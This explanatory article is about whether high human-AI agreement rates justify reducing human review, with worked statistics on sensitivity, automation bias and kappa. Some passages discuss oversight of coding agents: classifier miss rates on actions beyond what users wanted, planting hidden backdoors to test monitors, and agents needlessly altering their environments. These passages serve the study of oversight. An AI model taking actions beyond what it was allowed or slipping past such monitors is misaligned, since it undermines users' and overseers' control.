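# When agreement rates justify reducing human review of AI outputs

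## What has to be shown before human checks are cut

In human review of AI outputs, people check a model's judgments, such as whether a post breaks a platform's rules or what mark an essay deserves. Organisations often record the agreement rate, the share of checked outputs on which the reviewer and the model give the same judgment. When the rate stays above 95% for months, the reviewers appear to add very little, and managers look for ways to use fewer of them. The statistics relevant to reducing review come partly from medicine, where doctors compare a screening test's results with those of a better test, and partly from factory inspection.

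Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is now cutting human review. In March Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI systems would take over content enforcement "once we've seen them consistently perform better" than its current methods, and that it would rely less on outside reviewing firms. By June AI handled half of the company's review tasks, with a target of 90% by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). In November employees told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations, as reported in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Both accounts could be true, because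 an average over all content can improve while the results in some languages get worse.

### Four levels of review

Under full review, a person checks every output. Under sampling, people check a random share of the outputs, and the organisation uses what they find to judge the rest. Under selective review, people check the outputs that a rule picks out, such as all those the model flagged or had low confidence in. Meta's plan to keep human review for appeals against disabled accounts and for reports to law enforcement is an example. The last option is no review. Organisations can combine these options, and the mix matters because checking selected cases, unlike random sampling, reveals little about the outputs nobody checked.

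Manufacturers faced the same choice long ago. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, places sampling in "the middle of the road" between no inspection and 100% inspection. The American military originally used the method to test bullets in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship, and testing none risked failures in battle. Harold Dodge, who popularised the method with Harry Romig, wrote in 1942 that the amount of inspection should rise with the importance of what is at stake and fall as earlier inspections show better quality. The defensible part of the argument from agreement is the second half of that rule, that a good record justifies lighter checking.

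The order of work matters too. ASTM's standard E1994 covers replacing 100% inspection with sampling. An inspector first decides what protection is wanted, stated as a limit on the percentage of defective items, and only then analyses past inspection results to see what the quality has been and how much it has fluctuated. An organisation that starts from a high agreement rate and asks how much review it can drop has skipped the first step, so it has no limit to compare the record with.

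### From checked outputs to unchecked ones

To justify cutting human review with past agreement rates, an organisation has to assume that the outputs people checked resemble the ones nobody will check, and that next year's cases will resemble last year's. Cutting review also removes the chance to correct a wrong judgment in those outputs before it does harm.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes how researchers commonly justify using a large language model (LLM) to grade the outputs of other AI systems. They collect expert ratings on a convenience sample (cases that happened to be at hand) and compare them with the model's ratings. If agreement clears some threshold, they treat the model as a valid replacement, discard the human ratings and use only the model's from then on. Kim objects that a model can agree with people without rating the same thing they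 rate, and that researchers seldom justify the size of the validation sample. Agreement also varies by type of item, which a single overall figure can hide. In one study of empathic communication that Kim cites, chance-corrected agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) provides a careful example of the practice. Five experts labelled 135 examples to test three model judges. On each of the three scores, the judge agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, and the researchers took this as support for using the judges on the whole benchmark. That seems reasonable for a research benchmark, where a misjudged example hurts nobody, and Kim accepts that the approach may do for low-stakes work. The same agreement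 would be weaker support for using model judges on a stream of user messages that changes every week.

Kim instead proposes keeping a planned subsample of human ratings and using it to correct the model's. If the model's ratings account for 70% of the variation in the human ones, 2,000 model ratings and 65 human ratings estimate an average as precisely as 200 human ratings alone. Even a model this good therefore cuts the human work by only about two thirds, and matching that precision takes at least 60 human ratings, however many model ratings are added. The 70% has to be estimated in a pilot study, and if the pilot overestimates it, the human sample will be too small.

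*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about claims that cover a whole population of outputs. A company that wants to certify that few of its model's responses break a safety policy could certify a bad system or fail a good one. High average agreement between an AI judge and humans does not by itself keep the risk of either error within a stated limit, so the risk calculation has to include the judge's remaining errors.

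### A worked example

A hypothetical model judges 10,000 messages a week for policy violations, and 200 of them actually break policy. The base rate, which is the share of cases in the class being looked for, is therefore 2%. The model flags 120 of the 200 violations and wrongly flags 196 of the 9,800 harmless messages.

"In truth" here means according to the reference judgment, which counts as correct when someone scores the model. It usually comes from an expert or from several reviewers together. Medical researchers used to call it the gold standard, but according to *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, many now prefer "reference standard" because they doubted that the supposed gold standards were valid. Such doubts can be serious. In an exercise cited by *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI systems that write clinical notes, ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation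 errors were genuine. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.24, which left no consensus to serve as truth. The arithmetic here assumes that the reference judgment is always right and that the human reviewers always match it.

| | Violation | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 120 | 196 | 316 |
| Model passes | 80 | 9,604 | 9,684 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Four rates follow from the table:

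- The agreement rate is (120 + 9,604) / 10,000 = 97.24%.
- Sensitivity, the share of true violations that the model flags, is 120 / 200 = 60%.
- Specificity, the share of harmless messages that it passes, is 9,604 / 9,800 = 98%.
- The false omission rate, the share of passed outputs that are in truth violations, is 80 / 9,684 = 0.83%.

A manager who sees only the first figure would probably call the model excellent, although it lets through four violations in every ten. Harmless messages make up 98% of the total, so they dominate the agreement rate, and the model's record on violations barely moves it. Now replace the model with a rule that passes every message. The rule agrees with the reviewers on all 9,800 harmless messages and on none of the 200 violations, which gives an agreement rate of 98%. It beats the real model by three quarters of a percentage point and catches nothing. (Measures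 that correct for chance agreement exist largely to expose cases like this.)

The false omission rate is the most relevant to the decision, because the passed outputs are the ones people no longer check when review ends. It can also look harmless when many violations get through, since 0.83% of a large number of outputs is 80 violations a week, or about 4,160 a year. The rate also depends on the base rate. According to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, sensitivity and specificity are generally considered stable for a given test, whereas rates calculated within the flagged or the passed group change with how common the condition is.

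Suppose the organisation decides to review only the messages the model flags. The weekly load falls from 10,000 messages to 316, and reviewers reverse all 196 wrongful flags, but nobody catches the 80 violations the model missed. These uncorrected errors are all among the unflagged messages, where reviewers had agreed with the model 99.2% of the time, compared with 38% for flagged messages.

In one study, LLM checkers behaved much like the rule that passes everything. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, asked three LLMs to check the labels of BLiMP, a test made of pairs of English sentences, one labeled acceptable and the other not. About 20 people had judged each of 348 pairs, and 19 labels (5.5%) counted as bad because they lacked majority support. When choosing the better sentence, the LLMs agreed with the human majority on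 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, more often than a panel of five people did, but accepting all 348 labels unread would have scored about 94.5%. The LLMs caught only 9% to 20% of the bad labels, while a single human judge, who agreed with the majority on 86.9% of pairs, caught 47%. Anyone who chose a checker for this test by agreement rate would have picked an LLM, even though the human caught more bad labels. Nineteen bad labels is a small sample, and the gap was narrower on a French test with 112 of them, where the LLMs caught 38% to 46% and a single human judge caught 50%.

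Essay marks and quality ratings lie on an ordinal scale, where the labels have an order but the steps between them need not be equal. The agreement rate then depends on how close two scores must be to count as agreement. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, one judge used a five-level score on 135 examples. It matched the experts' combined score exactly on 66.7% of them and came within one level on 98.5%. The judge would therefore meet a 95% threshold only if scores one level apart counted as agreement.

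### Conditions for relying on the record

A record of agreement can support lighter checking if five conditions hold.

1. The reviewers can detect errors. Agreement is evidence only to the extent that the reviewer would have disagreed had the model been wrong. Someone who sees the model's answer and clicks "approve" produces 100% agreement with any model whatever. Expertise does not settle the matter either, given how far the ten clinicians were from agreeing. Kim's method assumes sound human ratings and, as Kim acknowledges, does nothing to repair unreliable ones.

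2. The measure tracks the errors that matter, and these depend on the use. Pinterest has an LLM label samples of content to estimate prevalence, the share of views that go to content breaking a policy. For that purpose false alarms do the most damage when violations are rare, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, show. The model in the example would report 316 violations in 10,000 messages, 3.16% where the truth is 2%. A moderation team using the same model to protect users would worry first about the 80 it missed. One agreement rate covers both kinds of error and cannot tell the two teams apart.

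3. There are enough checks, and chance alone chose them. In a simple random sample every output has the same probability of selection, so the sample has no built-in tilt towards easy cases. Size governs the remaining uncertainty, which a confidence interval expresses: a 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. If reviewers check 500 random messages and agree with the model on 486, the interval for the agreement rate runs from about 95.4% to 98.3%. But those 500 messages will contain only ten violations or so. If the model caught six of ten, the interval for its sensitivity would stretch from 31% to 83%. A sample can pin down agreement quite well and leave the rate of missed violations almost open.

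4. The cases stay alike. A new version of the model, a rewritten policy or a new kind of abuse can each make the old record a poor guide, and so can a change in the base rate alone. Meta lists areas where "adversarial actors are constantly changing their tactics", such as drug sales and scams, among the work best suited to its AI systems. The company may be right that software adapts faster than a large workforce. Those are also the areas where last year's agreement rate goes out of date soonest.

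5. There is a way back to fuller review. Somebody has to notice that errors have risen, which requires some continuing human checks, and trained people must be available to take up the work again. The second part is easy to lose. Meta employees described teams at two thirds or half of their former size, in Harrison Dupré's account, and others that the company had disbanded altogether.

Pinterest's system comes closer to meeting these conditions than a one-off validation does. Dobi and colleagues report that policy experts label a reference set before each launch, and that the company compares the LLM's estimates with the majority vote of three human labels. A measurement goes live only if the differences stay within limits set for that policy. After launch, people still review a random subsample of each day's items, and the team retests the model on fresh expert labels to catch drift, a change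 over time in the cases, the model or the policy that alters the error rate. When the estimate jumps, the team reruns the labelling and has experts check the violations that most affect it before accepting the change as real. The system costs less than a tenth of what human-only review did. It is also an easier case than most, because Pinterest uses the labels only for measurement, so a wrong label can distort a statistic but doesn't cause a post to be removed.

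## Whether a reviewer's agreement shows that the model was right

Many review tools show the model's answer before the reviewer has formed a judgment, and people who see the answer first tend to accept it even when it is wrong. This tendency is called automation bias. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

### How missed errors become agreement

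Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of its outputs, and reviewers notice 13.6% of those errors (the figure from the experiment described below) and never overturn a correct answer. They then disagree with 0.05 × 0.136 = 0.0068, or 0.68%, of outputs, so the agreement rate is 99.3%. A manager would probably conclude that the model is wrong less than 1% of the time, but its true error rate is about seven times the disagreement rate.

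More generally, let *e* be the model's error rate, *d* the share of errors that reviewers catch and *f* the share of correct answers that they wrongly overturn. Then

visible disagreement = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Even if reviewers never reject a correct output, the disagreement rate depends on two unknowns, the model's error rate and the share of errors that reviewers catch. A disagreement rate of 0.68% could come from a model that errs 0.68% of the time and reviewers who catch every error, or from a model that errs 13.6% of the time and reviewers who catch one error in twenty. The agreement rate can't distinguish between these cases, and collecting more of the same reviews doesn't help.

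A rising agreement rate is just as ambiguous, because it can mean that the model is making fewer errors or that reviewers are catching fewer of them. If the model keeps making errors on 5% of outputs while its reviewers go from catching 17% of those errors to catching 5%, agreement rises from 99.15% to 99.75%.

In the worked example, the model missed 80 violations and wrongly flagged 196 messages, a total of 276 errors in 10,000 messages. The table shows the result if reviewers who see the model's answers catch 13.6% of each kind of error and the organisation then scores the model against the reviewers' labels.

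| | True value | Value the reviewers' labels would give |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 97.24% | 99.62% |
| Violations in 10,000 messages | 200 | 300 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 96% |
| False omission rate | 0.83% | 0.11% |

The agreement rate changes by less than three points, but sensitivity goes from poor to excellent. This is because the reviewers accepted most of the model's mistakes, which are now counted as correct answers.

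### What people caught in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. By default, it used to ask for permission before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic switched several subscription plans to "auto mode", which replaces most of these prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block an action. Anthropic explained why in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

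Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people click through the prompts by reflex. That is plausible, but the two figures cannot prove it. Most commands are routine, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them, and someone can reject a plan out of preference without finding a mistake in it.

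Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with a known right answer. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number that only one side caught, and the rest of the table can be worked out by subtraction.

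| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 that the classifier allowed, but they caught six. Keeping the testers as a second check behind the classifier would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%.

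Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people at different points and can't show whether any one person's attention faded. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through prompts faster from the start.

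The main result is statistically solid, with a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 16%. The planted commands were "clearly dangerous", and reviewers would presumably have caught subtler ones less often. The study is weaker evidence of how people behave when their own work is at stake, because the testers had no code of their own to lose. Each tester was given only one planted command, so the study cannot show whether some reviewers are reliably good. Anthropic, which ran the study, makes the product and benefits when customers let it work unattended.

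The detection rate alone is not enough to judge the classifier, since one that blocked everything would have scored 100%. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic engineering post, reports a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions and a miss rate of 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Each case was included because an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a miss rate of 81.0% on deliberately ambiguous cases.

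Evidence from real use also favours auto mode, though less firmly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode at the time, and a model graded the harm.

Anthropic had a reasonable case for dropping the prompts in ordinary work because people caught few of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught most of them. The 97% approval rate added almost nothing to that case. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

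### Why people accept wrong answers

Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the results may not carry over to a real AI product in a clinic.

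Reviewers may also agree with a model because disagreeing takes more effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked suggested emissions figures against tables in company reports. Participants who had to correct any suggestion they marked wrong accepted more of the wrong ones. Bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference. People sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured automation, and attitude predicted performance better than any demographic factor. A tool that requires a written reason for rejection but only one click for approval will therefore tend to raise the agreement rate even if the model is no more accurate, and so will a review team of AI enthusiasts.

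In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much showing annotators a model's labels can distort its score. Annotators labelled the themes in 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York, with five people assigned to each excerpt. Without suggestions, a majority of the five chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When annotators saw GPT-4's labels first, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on the display. The researchers scored GPT-4 against each set of human labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly added labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although its answers were the same. Identifying themes is partly a matter of interpretation, so some annotators may have adopted a label because it was a fair reading. The effect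 may be smaller where answers are plainly right or wrong.

Agreement among the reviewers doesn't protect against this. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators also chose rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted. An organisation that checked its reviewers' consistency would have found that rise reassuring.

Better displays have not solved the problem so far. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

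### Rare errors are easier to miss

People who search for something rare miss more of it when it does appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. This matters for review because a better model makes errors rarer. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, including simulated baggage screening and the reading of medical images. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "absent", by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. That average may be somewhat inflated, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects. People's ability to tell targets from everything else hardly changed, and the researchers found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. In some of the experiments they cite, making targets rarer raised the miss rate from 10% to between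 30% and 40%.

Suppose a new version of a model halves its error rate from 4% to 2%, and the share of errors its reviewers miss rises from 10% to 35% because there are fewer errors to find. Reviewers then disagree with 1.3% of outputs, down from 3.6%. That drop of almost two thirds overstates the model's improvement, since its error rate fell only by half.

It is less clear how far this applies to content moderation, because most of the evidence comes from visual search, in which people hunt for an object in a picture. Caruso and colleagues also describe classification experiments in which people judged items one at a time and nobody told them whether they were right. Those people did the opposite and stretched the rare category to include milder cases. Moderators who never learn how their decisions turned out might therefore flag content that breaks no rule, so an organisation would need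 to measure its own reviewers' errors. Researchers are also still studying why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the misses to drifting attention.

### Blind review

In blind review, the reviewer judges the case without seeing the model's answer, and someone compares the two afterwards. This keeps the model's answer from influencing the reviewer, provided that nothing else reveals it. For example, a reviewer working through a queue that contains only flagged messages knows the model's answer for each one.

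An organisation may still want reviewers to see the model's answer before they make the final decision, because it can help them. It can record each reviewer's blind judgment first, then show the model's answer and allow a revision. The organisation can then use the blind judgments to assess the model and the revised ones as the final decisions. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used this order to test an AI judge of teaching videos. Twelve experts scored 12 videos on ten qualities, from 1 to 5, then saw the AI's scores and reasons and could revise their own scores.

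In the same study, the AI's measured error was smaller when the person making the reference judgment had seen the AI's opinion. Measured against the combined blind scores, the AI was off by 0.85 points on average, about the same as the median expert at 0.87. Measured against the verdicts of a researcher who had also read the AI's commentary, it was off by only 0.55. Some of that improvement could be real, since the researcher had more information, but there is no way to tell how much. Dong and colleagues sensibly treat the blind comparison as the main one.

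Blind review gives up any time that suggestions would save, but suggestions saved no time in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. Annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, although the assisted group also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions' quality.

### Planted errors

A blind reviewer can still miss things, so an organisation needs an estimate of *d*, the share of errors that its reviewers catch. The direct way is to plant errors with known answers among the ordinary work and count how many the reviewers correct. Airports already do this with software that projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags, tells the screener afterwards and records who found them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for companies whose AI agents do research and write code. Testers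 would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and report the share that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers missed.

An estimate of *d* makes it possible to solve the equation above for the true error rate. Suppose reviewers disagree with 0.68% of outputs and catch 27 of 200 planted errors, or 13.5%. Dividing 0.68% by 13.5% gives a true error rate of about 5%. This estimate is quite uncertain, because 27 out of 200 is compatible with a catch rate anywhere from 9.4% to 18.9%, which puts the error rate between 3.6% and 7.2%. That range is still far more informative than an agreement rate of 99.3%. If reviewers also overturn some correct answers, the disagreement rate used in this calculation should exclude those cases.

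The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier, the organisation overestimates how many errors its reviewers catch and underestimates the model's error rate. Planted errors also have to be clearly wrong on close inspection. Dong and colleagues altered 34 of the AI's scores, then discarded eight because the experts had no clear consensus or because the video alone wasn't enough to judge the score. If one altered score and one sound score were picked at random, the experts would have rated the altered one less credible about 77% of the time. That is well above chance, but these experts had just been told that the assistant could be wrong.

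Planting known targets can improve detection as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked people to find a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the displays. Scattering 50 known targets among 250 ordinary displays, with feedback after each, raised the share of real targets that people found. In another experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. A moderation team that plants only obvious spam would therefore probably improve mainly at finding obvious spam.

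Planting many known errors can lead reviewers to raise more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports two laboratory experiments modelled on breast screening, in which adding known targets raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. With the more realistic images, people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms than under the usual system of two readers. They were about as good at telling images with targets from images without them, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Heavy planting also distorts measurement, because reviewers who expect frequent errors are more alert than they would be in ordinary work. An organisation that wants an accurate estimate of *d* should therefore plant errors sparingly over a long period.

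### Second readers and adjudication

A second reader helps to the extent that the two people miss different things. If each misses 30% of errors independently, both miss only 9%. If they miss the same errors, the second reader adds nothing. Chen and Howe describe the system used by the main breast screening service in Victoria, Australia, in which two radiologists read each mammogram and a third decides when they differ. They also cite earlier experiments in which, when one searcher missed a target, the other usually missed it too. Becker and colleagues call the evidence on double reading inconclusive. The second reader should at least work without seeing the first one's answer, because people can defer to a colleague's answer just as automation bias leads them to defer to a model's.

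In adjudication, an expert settles the cases on which the reviewer and the model disagree. This prevents an organisation from counting every disagreement as the model's error, but it doesn't catch errors that both made. If a blind reviewer misses 30 of the 80 violations that the model missed in the worked example, the adjudicator sees the other 50, and the 30 are recorded as harmless. The adjudicator therefore also needs to review a random sample of the cases on which they agreed, without being told which cases those are.

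### When the experts disagree with each other

Even with these precautions, the reference judgment still comes from people who make mistakes. If two reviewers are each wrong on 5% of yes/no cases, independently, they agree with each other 90.5% of the time. A perfect model would agree with either of them only 95% of the time, because it would disagree whenever that reviewer was wrong. A model that had learned to copy one reviewer's mistakes would agree with that reviewer every time, so it would score higher than the perfect model despite being wrong on 5% of cases.

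Because of this ceiling, researchers often compare the model's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on AI in education, describes one such test, which compares a model with at least three annotators on 50 to 100 examples. This test is fairer than a fixed threshold such as 95%, but a model can still pass it while being consistently biased in one direction.

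In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations to see whether four AI models would notice that something was missing or would answer with unwarranted confidence. The same four models then judged the answers. Two independent clinicians rated 50 of the answers without knowing which model had written them or what the judges had decided. The stricter clinician rated 52% as suitably cautious, and the other rated 70% that way. They agreed on 74% of the answers, giving a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.47. The agreement rates in the table are calculated from Afrasyab's counts of disagreements.

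| Judge | Answers accepted as cautious | Agreement with stricter clinician | Agreement with more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 64% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 64% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 72% | 70% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 78% | 76% |

GPT-5.5 agreed with the more lenient clinician more often than the other clinician did, so a hospital that had recruited only the lenient clinician could have concluded that the model was as good a judge as a human. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the stricter clinician on 18 answers, and in 17 of those it had accepted an answer that the clinician considered overconfident. All four model judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other one. Fifty answers is a small sample, and the clinicians' disagreement leaves open which of them had the right standard.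 But if review is meant to catch unsafe answers, wrongly accepting an answer is the more serious error, and nearly all of GPT-5.5's errors would be of that kind if the stricter clinician was right.

Not all studies of model judges find this. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* found that a model's evaluations of answers to patients' questions about surgery were close to physicians' evaluations. It also warns that errors may be correlated when one AI system evaluates another.

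Adding more model judges does little to guard against agreement on wrong answers. Across all the answers they graded, Afrasyab's four judges agreed with each other 88% of the time on average, more often than the two clinicians did. All four judges approved 31 of the 50 answers that the clinicians rated, but the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of those 31, which the judges' ratings alone would not have shown.

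## Measuring agreement beyond chance, on yes/no and graded scales

Even when reviewers work blind and the reference judgment is sound, an agreement rate can be high just because violations are rare, as with the rule that passes every message. Statisticians have proposed several coefficients meant to remove this effect. Different coefficients can rank the same models in opposite orders, so an organisation that relies on one should know how it works.

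### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960. It compares the observed agreement between two raters with the agreement expected if each used the labels at the same rates but their answers were unrelated. In the worked example, the reviewers label 2% of messages as violations and the model flags 3.16%. If their answers were unrelated, both would choose "violation" for 0.02 × 0.0316 = 0.063% of messages and "harmless" for 0.98 × 0.9684 = 94.903%, so the expected agreement is 94.97%.

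With *Po* for the observed agreement and *Pe* for the expected agreement,

kappa = (*Po* − *Pe*) / (1 − *Pe*) = (0.9724 − 0.9497) / (1 − 0.9497) = 0.45.

Counting disagreements gives the same kappa. The model and the reviewers disagree on 276 messages, while unrelated answers would produce 503 disagreements. That is 45% fewer, so kappa is 1 − 276/503 = 0.45. The rule that passes everything disagrees with the reviewers on 200 messages, as many as unrelated answers with the same pass rate would produce, so its kappa is 0.

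Kappa subtracts the same 94.97% for chance agreement even if a reviewer read every message carefully and nobody guessed. Much of the argument about kappa is over whether that subtraction is fair.

### High agreement with a low kappa

An agreement rate of 97% can go with a kappa of only 0.45. Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), in *High agreement but low Kappa*, called this a paradox. It arises when one label dominates. The agreement expected by chance is then close to 1, so even a few disagreements remove much of the possible improvement over chance.

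In an extreme example from *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008), two raters judge whether each of 125 people has some trait. Both answer yes for 118 people and they split on the other seven, so they agree 94.4% of the time. Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa that assumes both raters answer yes at the same rate, is about −0.03. Gwet considers this contrary to intuition. But the raters never answered no about the same person, which is a good reason to worry if they are needed to identify people without the trait.

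A recent test of AI judges showed the same pattern. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), three people labeled 200 runs of AI coding agents, and their majority view served as the reference. One question was whether the agent had changed its computing environment in ways the task didn't require, for example by installing unnecessary software. Claude Sonnet 4.5, as judge, agreed with the majority label on 98% of runs, but its kappa was −0.01. Another question was whether the agent had read the right files. The labels there were more evenly split, and Gemini 3 Flash had similar agreement, 96.5%, but a kappa of 0.85.

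Do and colleagues attribute the near-zero kappas largely to the paradox, because violations were sparse. Agreement of 98% on 200 runs leaves four disagreements, and kappa can then be negative only if the judge and the people flagged none of the same runs. The results for all three judges are consistent only if the people found a single environment violation and every judge missed it. One violation is far too few to show how well a judge finds them, and the 98% agreement does not show this either.

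Feinstein and Cicchetti's second, less well-known paradox is that kappa can rise when raters differ more in how often they say yes. Suppose two raters agree on 60 of 100 cases. If one answers yes 60 times and the other 70 times, kappa is 0.13. If the second rater instead answers yes only 30 times, kappa is 0.26, because the larger difference in yes rates lowers the agreement expected by chance. A model that flags much more or much less often than the reviewers do can therefore receive a higher kappa than one that flags at a similar rate.

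### The case for AC1

Gwet objects to kappa's definition of chance agreement. In his view, raters agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, which happens in only some cases. If two people recognise an ordinary greeting as harmless, neither has guessed, so he sees no reason to discount their agreement.

Nobody can observe which cases those are, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the raters use the two labels. If *p* is the average share of cases that the two raters label as violations, the estimate is 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals 1 when the labels split evenly and approaches 0 when nearly every case gets the same label. A guess leads to agreement half the time, so the expected agreement is 2*p*(1 − *p*). Gwet puts this into the same formula as kappa and calls the result AC1, for "agreement coefficient". The expected agreement cannot exceed 0.5, as *High Agreement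 and High Prevalence* points out, whereas kappa's can approach 1.

In the worked example, *p* is (0.02 + 0.0316) / 2 = 0.0258, which makes the expected agreement 0.0503. Then

AC1 = (0.9724 − 0.0503) / (1 − 0.0503) = 0.97.

For the rule that passes everything, *p* is 0.01 and AC1 is 0.98, so it scores higher than the model that catches 120 violations, even though it catches none. A model that flagged 316 messages at random would have an AC1 of about 0.95.

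The formula fails here because of its assumptions about guessing. Gwet's formula assumes that an unsure rater chooses each label half the time, but an unsure moderator with a long queue will probably pass the message. It also assumes that each rater recognises both kinds of case equally well, whereas the model in the example has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 98%. The rule that passes everything ignores the content of every message, yet the formula counts hardly any of its answers as guesses because they are so uniform.

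AC1 is easier to justify for comparing groups of cases with different mixes of labels. In *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, Mohtadi and Demartini (2026) studied LLMs that judged whether passages were relevant to search queries. Only 27% of the passages in one collection and 15% in the other were relevant. Mohtadi and Demartini grouped similar query-passage pairs into clusters to find the topics on which models and people disagreed. In clusters where nearly all the labels were the same, kappa fell towards zero, while AC1 still varied from cluster to cluster, which is useful for locating disagreement.

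But most of the variation comes from the agreement rate itself. In the worked example, AC1 differs from the agreement rate by about a tenth of a percentage point. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* likewise found AC1 very close to the observed agreement when the raters agreed on only one of the two labels. Switching from the agreement rate to AC1 therefore makes very little difference for a moderation team when violations are rare.

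### The case for balanced accuracy

In December 2025, Collot, Fraser and colleagues, most of them at Meta, argued in *Balanced Accuracy* against using any of these measures to choose an AI judge. They reason that kappa measures how consistent two raters are, whereas a company choosing a judge wants to know how often it is right. If the true labels are known, a correction for chance is irrelevant. They recommend balanced accuracy, the plain average of sensitivity and specificity, which is (0.60 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.79 for the model in the worked example and (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.50 for the rule that passes everything. Like the two rates it averages, balanced accuracy should stay about the same when violations become rarer.

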